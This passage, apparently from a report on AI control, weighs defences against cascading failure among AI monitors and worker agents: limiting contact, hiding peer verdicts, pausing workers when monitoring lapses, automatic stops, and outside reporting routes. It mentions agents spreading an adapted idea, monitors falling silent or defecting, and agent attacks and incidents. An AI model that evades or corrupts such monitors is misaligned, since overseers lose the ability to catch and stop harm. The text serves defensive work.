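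*Separation* means limiting which agents can see or message one another. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this with AI agents. When the first infected agent could reach only one teammate, far fewer of the others took up its idea. But the researchers had developed the messages carrying that idea in a team where everybody could talk to everybody. Messages they developed for long chains of agents travelled much further. Separation may therefore work less well against an idea already adapted to it.

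When monitors imitate their neighbours, giving each one fewer neighbours can make silence spread more easily. A monitor with a threshold of 20% and ten neighbours falls silent once two of them do. If the company cuts its neighbours to five, one is enough. It is safer to hide all the other verdicts until each monitor has given its own. But separated monitors cannot combine what they know, which they may need to do to recognise an operation split among many agents, as in the 2025 espionage campaign. Comparing their verdicts afterwards recovers some of this, but takes longer.

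*Stopping workers when monitoring lapses* reduces the load instead of adding capacity. If two of the ten monitors fail and the others can each read 100 logs a day, the company can pause the workers that produce 100 of the 900 daily logs. The eight remaining monitors can then read the other 800 logs with no capacity to spare, and eight ninths of the work continues under full monitoring.

Motter (2004), in *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, found that the same idea works in the overload model. Nodes that carry little traffic for others still generate traffic of their own, so switching some of them off right after the first failure relieves the rest. In a network where each node could carry 50% more than its normal load, removing the busiest 0.1% of nodes left about 6% of the network connected, compared with about 60% when the deliberate shutdowns were used. The cascade continued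 if too few nodes were switched off, but with too many, the shutdowns themselves caused most of the damage.

The principal has to act before the overload spreads, which is difficult if a person must first notice the lapse. A monitor that approves actions in advance can make the stop automatic, provided the worker has to wait whenever the monitor gives no answer. This gives a worker trying to finish its task a reason to keep the monitor running, but it also means that a fault in the monitor halts useful work. An automatic stop does not help with a defecting or redirected monitor, because that monitor still gives answers. People have stopped AI agents during real incidents, but those were emergency stops after harm had begun, so they did not test this method.

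*An outside reporting route* lets one monitor or worker report a problem even if all the others stay silent. The report has to go directly to somebody outside the group, because a message that passes through other agents can get lost or reinterpreted. In Granovetter's terms, the route helps only if the group has not reached at least one agent's threshold for joining in. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had no such route, and Idowu and colleagues' designs for whistleblower agents are untested.

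Outsiders should be able to use the reporting route too, since a student with no connection to the exercise raised the alarm about the Mythos 5 agent. Opening it widely would bring in more mistaken and malicious reports. Somebody other than the usual reviewer would have to read them, because that reviewer already gets 90 alerts a day and new warnings would join the same queue.
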